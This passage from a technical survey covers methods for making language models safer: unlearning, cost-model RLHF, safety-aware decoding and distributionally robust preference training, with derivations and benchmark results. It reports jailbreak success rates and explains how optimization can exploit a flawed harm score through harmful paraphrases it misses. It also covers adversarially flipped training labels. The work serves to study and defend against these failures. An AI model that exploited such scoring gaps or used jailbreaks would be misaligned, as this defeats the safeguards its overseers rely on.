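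The measured improvement in safety depends on which classifier is used. The 5 percent success rate given earlier for attacks on the input vectors comes from the StrongREJECT classifier. With the HarmBench classifier, the success rate on the same harmful behaviours was 75.6 percent. According to Simko and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier tends to label a response harmful based on its first few words, even when the rest is nonsense.

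*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses optimal transport to choose which sanitized state to move a hidden state toward when that hidden state is linked to a sensitive fact. The transport cost is the squared length of the arc between the two states. Because only one state is being moved, the plan reduces to choosing the nearest sanitized state, as in the derivation above.

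### Listing what to keep

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) specify what the model should still do instead of listing harms. They train it on examples from one field, such as medicine, with the ordinary likelihood loss, and add a second loss that lowers the average log probability of text the model itself generates. This is equivalent to moving the next-token distribution toward a uniform one, in which every token has equal probability. Because uniform output would be gibberish, the system returns a fixed refusal when the distribution is closer to uniform than a set threshold.

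On Llama-3.2-1B, jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, succeeded 52.5 and 51.1 percent of the time on two test sets. After exclusive unlearning for medicine, they succeeded 0.0 and 0.3 percent of the time. Standard unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples stopped every undisguised harmful request, but jailbreaks still succeeded 21.0 and 22.9 percent of the time. Sasaki and colleagues found that in the model's hidden states, jailbreak wording moves a harmful request toward ordinary requests, and so out of the region that standard unlearning covers, but does not move it toward medicine.

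The model loses nearly all of its abilities outside the retained field. Llama-3.2-1B's average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 36.7 to 36.1 percent, but when OLMo-2-7B kept only medicine, its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 71.3 to 0.4 percent. Fine-tuning on only 400 ordinary examples also weakened the protection, raising the attack success rate to about 40 percent. The method relies on harmful requests being unlike the retained field, so it may do little to stop a medical model from answering a question about lethal drug doses.

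### Charging for harm with a cost model

The closest match to the harm term is a method by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They train a cost model $C$ that scores a response from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, and then maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_P[C] - \delta\big),$$

where $r$ is a reward for helpfulness and $\delta$ the highest acceptable average cost. A KL penalty limits change. In an earlier method, Safe RLHF, the weight on the cost keeps adjusting during training, whereas here $\lambda$ is fixed.

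The word "certifiable" refers to a bound on how far the average cost can exceed the limit. Suppose rewards span a range of width $B$. A model that exceeds the limit by $v$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda v$ and gains at most $B$ in reward over a model that respects the limit, so at the optimum $v \le B/\lambda$. With $B = 10$ and $\lambda = 100$, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. The published theorem bounds the absolute reward by $R_{\max}$ and requires $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ to keep the excess below $\epsilon$. If rewards can be negative, $B$ may be $2R_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ then has to be twice as large. The guarantee covers the average score over all responses, and Pandit and colleagues state that it does not apply to individual ones. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, and in practice they use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by experiment.

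Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. It won 59.5 percent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54.4 percent on helpfulness, counting ties as half. Against two newer methods, its harmlessness win rates were only 51.9 and 51.3 percent. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, 106 of its responses were rated safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but the ratings came from the same cost model used to train it.

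### Avoiding listed concepts while writing

*DIESEL*, by Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), changes how the model's next token is chosen without changing its weights. The user describes unwanted concepts in plain language, for example "violence and violent crimes". At each step, the system appends each of the five most probable next tokens to the response so far and embeds the results with a small sentence encoder. A token's safety score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity to any listed concept. Each token receives a bonus of 15 times its safety score times the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the system picks the token with the largest sum of probability and bonus. If the scores run from 0.6 to 0.7, the safest token's bonus is 15 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15 larger than the least safe token's, and if they run from 0.6 to 0.8, the difference is 0.6, which usually decides the choice.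 When no candidate scores at least 0.6, the system stops and refuses.

This rule steers the model away from harmful outputs, but it can only favor tokens that already have a high probability, which guards against drifting into nonsense. On Llama 3, it lowered the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak attack from 93 to 22 percent and that of another attack, AutoDAN, from 61 to 19 percent. On Vicuna, an older model, a third attack still succeeded 40 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. Accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by at most 2 points, and responses took 1.3 to 2 times as long. Ganon and colleagues report that the method works poorly for vague concepts such as misinformation, where harm depends on facts outside the text. An encoder that tracks topic may also score a helpful warning about violence as close to violence.

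### Transport between weights

*OPT-OUT*, by Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), applies optimal transport to a language model's weights rather than its outputs, so none of the results about output distributions apply. It makes the model forget everything about a particular person by combining negative preference optimization, ordinary training on other material, and a sliced Wasserstein distance between the model's current weights and its original ones.

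A small distance between weights does not imply similar behaviour either. Transport compares two collections of points without regard to order. If the method treats the rows of a weight matrix as points and training swapped two of them, the distance would be zero, but the model could behave quite differently.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the regularizer raised a combined score for forgetting from 82.6 to 87.8 out of 100, while the score for retained knowledge stayed at 46.6. Using Euclidean distance between the weights instead gave scores of 81.5 and 46.2. Manhattan distance prevented most of the forgetting, which the paper attributes to overly strong regularization, so the comparison may partly reflect how strong each penalty was.

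### When the harm score is wrong

The main objection to penalizing harmful outputs is that training on a harm score also trains the model on the score's mistakes. Pandit and colleagues had people check 898 responses that their cost model had classified as safe, and 56 were unsafe. Errors in the other direction make a model less useful, because they teach it to avoid subjects it could discuss safely. The cost model from Safe RLHF gave a harm score of 0.80 to a response that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith, apparently because the response mentioned picking locks.

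Optimization makes missed harms worse because it favours harmful outputs that the score misses. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 close paraphrases, each equally harmful and at a transport cost of 0.05, and the score independently misses 5 percent of harmful texts. The chance that it misses at least one paraphrase is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. With $k = 1$, a missed paraphrase has a total of 0.05, while the safe explanation has 0.3, so training moves the answer to the paraphrase. The measured harm drops to zero even though the new answer is just as harmful. The transport term contributes to this failure by favouring small edits, which are the most likely to leave the harm in place.

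A KL limit does not solve the problem. It restricts how far a flawed reward can lead the model astray but "does not repair the proxy itself" (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

Repulsive losses also depend on labels, however, and the ground cost extends those labels to all other texts with no check that the result is correct. People can test whether a harm score is correct for each output. The developer can use the 56 errors above to calculate an error rate and as examples for retraining. A transport distance of 0.8 cannot be tested this way because it is not an estimate of harm.

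The paraphrase example also suggests making the score harder to exploit by penalizing each output according to the highest score among its close neighbours. The missed paraphrase would then receive the same penalty as the 19 that the score caught. Moitra and colleagues note that formulas of this kind, which weigh a score against a transport cost, also describe the worst case in distributionally robust optimization. However, this method would penalize safe texts that are nearly identical to dangerous ones. For example, "withhold the study drug" would receive the penalty for "administer the study drug".

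## Distributionally robust training: theory and evidence

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over a set of collected examples, which helps later only if new examples resemble the old ones. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares for a mismatch. It replaces the average with the worst average over an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the training data:

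$$\min_\theta\; \max_{P:\, D(P, \hat P) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell_\theta(z)].$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\ell_\theta(z)$ is the model's loss on it, $\hat P$ gives equal probability to each collected example, and $D$ is a distance or divergence. If the examples the model receives in use follow a distribution inside the set, their average loss cannot exceed the worst-case average loss that training minimized. Engineers apply the same idea to control systems. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that plan for the worst law of motion inside a Wasserstein ball around an estimated one.

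In earlier sections, the transport distance measured how far a model's outputs were from a reference. Here it measures how far hypothetical data is from the real training data, and the model's outputs affect only the loss.

### An adversary with a transport budget

Let $D$ be a transport cost with ground cost $c$. Choosing the worst distribution then means choosing a plan $\gamma(\hat z, z)$ that moves each collected example $\hat z$ to new positions $z$ at a total cost of at most $\rho$. For any number $k \ge 0$ and any such plan, the unspent budget $\rho - \sum \gamma(\hat z, z)\,c(z, \hat z)$ is not negative, so adding $k$ times that amount can only raise the average loss:

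$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)] \;\le\; k\rho + \sum_{\hat z, z} \gamma(\hat z, z)\,\big[\ell(z) - k\,c(z, \hat z)\big] \;\le\; k\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat z \sim \hat P}\Big[\sup_z\,\{\ell(z) - k\,c(z, \hat z)\}\Big].$$

The second step replaces the bracket for each $\hat z$ with its largest possible value. The right-hand side no longer depends on the plan, so it bounds the worst case for every $k$, and the smallest bound is the best. When there are finitely many possible examples, choosing the plan is a linear program, and linear-programming duality turns the best bound into an equality:

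$$\max_{P:\,\mathrm{OT}_c(P, \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)] \;=\; \inf_{k \ge 0}\Big\{k\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat z \sim \hat P}\Big[\sup_z\,\{\ell(z) - k\,c(z, \hat z)\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Most papers write $\gamma$ for $k$, but here $\gamma$ already stands for the plan.

The formula describes an adversary who moves each example to wherever the loss minus $k$ times the distance moved is highest. This is the harm penalty from the last section with the signs reversed, since examples now move to increase loss instead of outputs moving to reduce harm.

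Suppose the data consist of one example with loss 0.2. A rewording at transport cost 0.1 has loss 0.5, and an unrelated request at cost 1 has loss 1.5. The rewording adds 3 to the loss per unit of cost, and the unrelated request adds 1.3. With a budget of 0.05, the adversary therefore moves half of the probability to the rewording, and the worst-case average loss is 0.35. The dual gives the same value at $k = 3$, since 3 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.35. With a budget of 0.55, the adversary can put half of the probability on each of the two alternatives, for an average loss of 1.0.

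### A small radius penalizes sensitivity

If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz and $D$ is $W_1$, the worst average exceeds the ordinary one by at most $L\rho$, by the same argument that limited harm near a safe reference. With $W_2$ the adversary's budget is $\rho^2$ in squared distance. For small moves $\delta$, the loss changes by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g = \nabla_z \ell(\hat z)$ is its gradient with respect to the example. The adversary's best move and its net gain are then

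$$\delta = \frac{g}{2k}, \qquad \sup_\delta\,\{g\cdot\delta - k\|\delta\|^2\} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{4k}.$$

Write $G^2$ for the average of $\|g\|^2$ over the data. Minimizing $k\rho^2 + G^2/(4k)$ gives $k = G/(2\rho)$, and the worst average is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell] + \rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\|\nabla_z \ell\|^2}.$$

A small transport set thus acts like a penalty on how quickly the loss changes when the examples change. If two examples have gradients of lengths 3 and 4 and the radius is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.35, and the adversary moves the more sensitive example by 0.113 and the other by 0.085.

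### A Kullback-Leibler set changes the weights instead

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat P)$ is infinite as soon as $P$ gives any probability to an example outside the data. An adversary limited by KL divergence therefore cannot invent or alter examples and can only change how much each one counts. The worst weights have the form

$$p_i \;\propto\; e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ falls as the radius grows. With losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.0 and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 11, 19 and 70 percent, and the average loss rises from 0.97 to 1.55.

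Reweighting prepares a model for new proportions of familiar examples, such as a higher share of medical questions than the data contained, while a transport set also includes new examples. The ground cost determines which of these count as close. If that cost is computed from embeddings, it has the weaknesses described earlier, and the adversary may also move a prompt to a point in the embedding space that matches no real text. Mislabelled examples are a risk for both sets, because a wrong label often produces a high loss and the adversary favours high-loss examples.

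### Direct preference optimization

Most robust methods tested on language models start from direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))$, where $r$ is an unknown reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$.

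Reinforcement learning from human feedback would first estimate $r$ and then maximize it with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. By the formula for a KL limit in the last section, with reward in place of harm, the best model is $Q(y \mid x) = Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

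The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is the margin

$$m = \beta\log\frac{Q_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{Q_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

and DPO minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$. The method needs no separate reward model. At the start $m = 0$ and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.139 and the loss 0.626. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO never stops widening the gap, even for a pair whose label is wrong.

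### Wasserstein DPO and KLDPO

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) put an ambiguity set around the whole collection of prompts, responses and labels. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) defines this set by Wasserstein distance, while KLDPO uses KL divergence.

Their theory covers log-linear models, in which the log probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing term. The vector of weights $\theta$ has length at most $B$. The theory also assumes coverage: under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the difference between the two responses' features must vary by at least $\lambda$ in every direction. A large enough transport set breaks this assumption, because the adversary could make the two responses in every pair identical. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,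 the weights $\hat\theta$ learned from $n$ examples satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{g^2\lambda^2 n}}, \qquad K = \log(1 + e^{4\beta B}), \qquad g = \beta^2\,\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B),$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the best robust solution with unlimited data. The error itself therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes sixteen times as much data. For ordinary DPO the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and halving takes four times as much.

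The constants make the bound weak in practice. With $\beta = 0.1$, $B = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound falls below the largest possible error only when $n$ exceeds about 27 million. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) also points out a gap in the proof. The proof establishes a concentration result for one fixed $\theta$ and then applies it to the learned $\theta$, which depends on the data.

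#### What the computer minimizes

Searching over all distributions during training is infeasible, so Xu and colleagues use approximations. For WDPO, they add the gradient penalty derived above to the DPO loss, so training doesn't compute a transport distance or move any examples. This approximation is accurate for radii that shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, but in practice they fix the penalty's strength at 0.005 or 0.01. For KLDPO, they use the exponential weights above.

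A low temperature in KLDPO can make those weights extreme. At $\tau = 0.005$, the smallest value in the benchmark results, an example whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. Training with the formula as published would then use little more than the hardest example in each batch.

#### Tests under shifted preferences

In a small test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear and then shifted the evaluation toward anger. DPO scored best near the training mixture but got much worse as the shift grew, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In a second test, they trained LLaMA 3.2 1B on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs such as honesty and verbosity, and scored it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, though none of these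 objectives measures harm on its own.

They also trained models on overall ArmoRM scores and ran general benchmarks. On LLaMA 3.2 3B, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was 55 percent with DPO, 62 with WDPO and 74 with KLDPO. On mathematics problems, the three scored 8, 6 and 19 percent. Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on the 8-billion-parameter model because they had limited computing resources. The Wasserstein penalty takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate through a gradient. KLDPO raised the mathematics score on the larger model from 3 percent to 22 or 24, depending on $\tau$, but lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 44 to between 34 and 36.

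These gains may be partly due to a weak baseline. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) fine-tuned the same 3B and 8B models with ordinary DPO, using different training data and a single pass. Their models scored 21.4 and 19.5 percent on the leaderboard's mathematics problems, similar to the 19 and 24 percent with KLDPO. KLDPO may have prevented damage that a gentler run of DPO would not have caused.

### Robust REBEL

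Sahu and Wells replace DPO with REBEL, which treats alignment as a regression problem. In each round, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training then fits the change in the responses' log probability ratio to the difference in reward by minimizing the squared error. The robust version minimizes the worst average squared error over a Wasserstein, KL or $\chi^2$ set of distributions.

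Squared-error loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the small factor $g$ that weakened the WDPO bound does not appear. Sahu and Wells first prove the same slow $n^{-1/4}$ rate with better constants. They then prove a faster rate, in which the squared error shrinks like $d/n$ for $d$ features, up to logarithms, as in non-robust training. The fast rate is proved for Wasserstein and KL sets, under further technical conditions, and conjectured for $\chi^2$. They expect it to hold for DPO losses too if similar conditions can be verified. The slow rate therefore seems to be a limitation of the first proof rather than a necessary consequence of robustness.

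The $\chi^2$ set also only reweights the data. If $w_i$ is the factor by which the adversary changes the weight of example $i$, the factors average 1, and a radius of $\varepsilon$ limits their average square to $1 + \varepsilon$. For any threshold $t$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(\ell_i - t) \;\le\; t + \sqrt{1 + \varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, \ell_i - t)^2}.$$

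The smallest value over all $t$ is the worst case, so the computer has only one number to search for, and only examples with losses above the threshold matter. (Sahu and Wells print $2\varepsilon$ in place of $1 + \varepsilon$. With a radius below ½, their expression falls without limit as $t$ decreases, so this is probably a misprint.)

The Wasserstein set uses the same gradient penalty as WDPO. They repeated the test with fear and anger on 64 held-out prompts. Ordinary DPO and REBEL both lost reward as the mixture shifted. The Wasserstein and KL versions of REBEL were more stable. The $\chi^2$ version was the most stable on this shift, although its set can only reweight examples, not move them as the Wasserstein set can.

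Sahu and Wells also report that robust REBEL outperformed the other methods on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, without training on it. The score is based on how often training widened the gap in log probability between the reply people chose and the one they rejected, not on text the model writes, so a high score does not show that the model's own answers are less harmful.

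### Total variation and a direct safety score

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) limits the adversary by total variation. In each batch, the adversary can move up to a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the easiest examples to the hardest one. In a batch of ten with $\rho = 0.2$, the two easiest examples lose all their weight and the hardest goes from 10 to 30 percent. At $\rho = 1$, the hardest example gets all the weight.

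They applied this to reward models, PPO and DPO, training Gemma 2B on a public preference dataset. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. It includes a safety category, so this is one of the few safety measurements of a distributionally robust method. The table gives the percentage of pairs scored correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
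|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| $\rho = 0.2$ | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| $\rho = 0.4$ | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| $\rho = 0.6$ | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| $\rho = 1.0$ | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

A small radius improved reasoning but not safety, and a large one reduced the safety score to chance level. Mandal and colleagues say it is unclear why robustness should help with reasoning.

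Robust PPO left the safety score nearly unchanged. The score was 40.0 with ordinary PPO and between 38.5 and 41.2 with robust PPO at every radius, each measured in a single run.

They also tested the models on HHH Alignment, which mixes comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Robust DPO scored 70.6 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 64.5 at $\rho = 1$, compared with 69.2 for ordinary DPO. Because the score combines all three qualities, the 1.4-point gain at $\rho = 0.8$ could have come from any of them.

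On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, the score rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at a radius of $\rho = 0.4$. The best radius differed from test to test, and a developer has no obvious way to choose it before knowing what shift will occur. Total variation also treats replacing one example with another as an equally large change whichever examples are involved, and Mandal and colleagues suggest trying distances designed for text.

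### Are the labels the main uncertainty?

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* against ambiguity sets that cover all of the data. A preference example has a prompt, two responses and a label. Developers can inspect the prompts and produce the responses themselves, and uncertainty about both shrinks as they collect more. Labels stay noisy however many are collected, because people disagree and contradict their own earlier judgments, and the language models that now often replace them also make errors. They therefore conclude that robustness should concentrate on the labels. They add that an adversary that can change every part of an example may put weight on prompts and responses that would never occur, so training prepares for irrelevant cases and improves more slowly on real ones.

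In DPO-PRO, the adversary changes only the preference probabilities, not the texts. Let $q$ be the estimated probability that people prefer the first response, for example the share of annotators who chose it. The adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ that satisfies $(p - q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$. It picks the lowest such $p$ if the model favours the first response and the highest if the model favours the second. If $q = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the model favours the first response, the adversary lowers the probability by 0.145, to about 0.56.

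Flipping a label changes the loss by the margin $m$, because $-\log\sigma(-m) + \log\sigma(m) = m$. The robust loss is therefore the DPO loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|m|$, unless $p$ reaches 0 or 1. Training needs no search or approximation. For a given margin, the penalty is largest when the labels are evenly split and zero when the label is certain. The method therefore changes nothing when each pair has a single yes-or-no label, unless the developer first softens the labels by hand.

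Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They simulated label noise by mixing each preference probability with its opposite. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen one. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that uses a KL set. The DPO-PRO row reports the best of three radii in each column, which slightly favours DPO-PRO.

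| Method | Reward model, no noise | Reward model, 0.3 | Reward model, 0.6 | GPT-4o mini, no noise | GPT-4o mini, 0.3 | GPT-4o mini, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO | 32.6 | 27.8 | 24.1 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 29.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that the reward model ranks DPO-PRO first at every noise level, but at 0.3 it trails both alternatives. It leads under both judges only at 0.6. This much noise reverses the labels on average, turning a true preference of 0.9 into 0.42, so any method that learns less from the labels would look better.

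They also had Llama 3 8B write reward functions for a maternal health programme that allocates a limited number of phone calls. With noise of 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9 percent of comparisons and DPO won 45.0 percent. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3 percent and DPO won 55.0 percent. It is hard to see why a method would do so much better with worse labels, so these percentages may contain a lot of random variation.

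The argument about labels is persuasive for matters of taste, but it applies less well to safety. People may disagree about which of two refusals is more polite, but few would dispute that explaining how to build a bomb is worse than declining. Jailbreaks usually succeed through unfamiliar wording, which leaves the right label as obvious as before. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, training that stopped nearly all harmful answers to plain requests still failed against 63 percent of rewritten ones. Accurate labels on the original prompts would not have prevented those failures.

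### Three sources of shift at once

Jian and Yang allow for shifts in labels, prompts and user groups together. Their method, TPO, uses a separate transport set for each.

Labels can only be flipped, and each flip has a ground cost of 1. An adversary with budget $\rho_S$ flips that share of the labels whenever the margin is positive, which adds $\rho_S\max(0, m)$ to the loss. The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, $\log((1 - \rho_S)/\rho_S)$, which is 4.6 for a budget of 1 percent and 2.9 for 5 percent. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin without limit. With only two labels, however, the ground cost does not reflect meaning, and the transport set is a total variation set. The same is true of the groups, because every change of group has the same ground cost.

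The adversary can change only the prompts, because changing a response carries an infinite transport penalty. It adds a vector to each prompt's embedding, and the penalty is half the vector's squared length. Jian and Yang apply the dual formula above but keep the penalty weight $k$ fixed. They also limit how far each embedding may move and search for the vector with a few steps of gradient ascent.

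These shortcuts change what the loss guarantees. For any fixed $k$, the inequality at the start of the derivation shows that the exact dual expression is an upper bound on the worst case. With a limit on each move, the expression may fall below the worst case, because the true adversary can use the whole budget on a few distant moves. The convergence theorem covers the version without the limit. Its rate is again $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is now the size of the smallest group.

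One test of TPO used a benchmark built from the same emotion data. The benchmark replaces words in the prompts with synonyms, changes the mixture of emotions that the labels reward, and changes the proportions of six groups of examples. With all three shifts together, Qwen2.5 0.5B ranked 85.3 percent of pairs correctly after TPO and 82.6 percent after DPO. In the worst group, it ranked 79.9 percent correctly after TPO and 76.4 percent after DPO.

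Training with only one kind of robustness gives some evidence on the argument about labels. On Qwen, protecting only the prompts gave 84.4 percent under the combined shift, while protecting only the labels gave 83.2 percent. Protecting the prompts was also better when only the preferences had shifted, at 85.0 percent against 83.3 percent. This is one small model on one dataset, but the result does not support treating the texts as fixed.

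TPO was also tested on deliberately corrupted training labels. When labels were flipped at random, rDPO, which was designed for random flips, did best. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the largest difference in reward, Dr. DPO did well at low rates of corruption and TPO did best at higher ones. The limit on the margin may explain TPO's advantage, since it keeps the model from becoming very confident about a flipped pair. The test measured accuracy on clean preferences, not whether the model produced harmful outputs.

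### Where Wasserstein sets helped

Two studies compared WDPO with a method that only reweights the data. The first three rows below come from Xu and colleagues, whose reweighting method is KLDPO. The other four come from Jian and Yang, who used a version of TPO that reweights groups. All figures are percentages. For LLaMA 1B on IFEval, the table shows each robust method's result under its better setting.

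| Model | Test | WDPO | Reweighting | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | IFEval | 52 | 56 | 48 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | IFEval | 62 | 74 | 55 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | mathematics | 6 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | prompts with synonyms | 85.1 | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | combined shift | 84.2 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | prompts with synonyms | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | combined shift | 86.7 | 87.5 | 87.4 |

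In these rows, WDPO beats reweighting on Qwen and loses to it on LLaMA. WDPO did lead KLDPO on a few of Xu and colleagues' LLaMA benchmarks, but only by about a point, as in mathematics on the 1B model (9 percent against 8). WDPO's best case is the synonym test, where its worst-group accuracy was 82.2 percent, against 77.0 for DPO. A transport set should help there, because synonyms produce new text that is close to the original in an embedding space. On LLaMA, however, WDPO showed no average gain under the same shift.

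Testing whether transport itself helps would require further controls. WDPO's penalty is a first approximation that ignores everything beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each example. One control would be to repeat the training with the embeddings shuffled among the tokens, as suggested earlier for repulsive losses. If accuracy when synonyms are substituted did not fall, the gain would come from general smoothing and have little to do with meaning.

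### What carries over to safety objectives

These methods all use a distance to limit change. They prepare the model for data near the training data, and the protection weakens as the radius grows. In the experiment by Mandal and colleagues, safety scores fell as the radius grew. This supports using transport as attractive losses do, where a small distance guarantees a small change in some average. None of the methods rewards a model for being far from anything, so their results are not evidence for or against repulsion from harmful text.

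A developer could apply the same mathematics directly to safety by replacing the loss with $H_\theta(x)$, the average harm of the model's responses to prompt $x$. The dual formula would then give an upper bound on average harm over any collection of prompts within $\rho$ of the tested ones. The earlier ceiling on harm applied only to prompts whose distance to a safe reference someone had measured, but this bound would also cover collections that include unmeasured prompts.

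Such a limit would still apply only to average harm. Suppose 1 percent of users send jailbreaks at distance 1 from the tested prompts, and everyone else sends prompts like the tested ones. The users' prompts are then at most 0.01 from the tested prompts in $W_1$. If every jailbreak works and nothing else causes harm, average harm is 0.01, so a model can meet a limit of 0.01 and still fail against every attack.

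The gradient penalty would not detect even that much. If harm is zero near every tested prompt and jumps to 1 farther away, the gradient there is zero, and so is the penalty. To find such jailbreaks, a developer has to search among prompts far from the tested ones, as automated attacks do.

An ambiguity set does not repair a repulsive loss either. Suppose a developer worries that the harmful reference $H$ is unrepresentative and wants the model to be far from every distribution $H'$ within $\rho$ of it. By the triangle inequality, $W_1(Q, H') \ge W_1(Q, H) - \rho$. The mixture $H' = (1-s)H + sQ$ reaches this limit, because the dual form of $W_1$ puts it at distance $s\,W_1(Q, H)$ from $H$ and $(1-s)\,W_1(Q, H)$ from $Q$, and the developer's adversary can choose $s = \rho/W_1(Q, H)$. As long as the model is more than $\rho$ away from $H$, the worst-case distance is therefore exactly

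$$\min_{H':\,W_1(H, H') \le \rho} W_1(Q, H') = W_1(Q, H) - \rho.$$

Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so training would proceed as before. In the earlier example, the model that writes phishing emails would still score better than the one that refuses.
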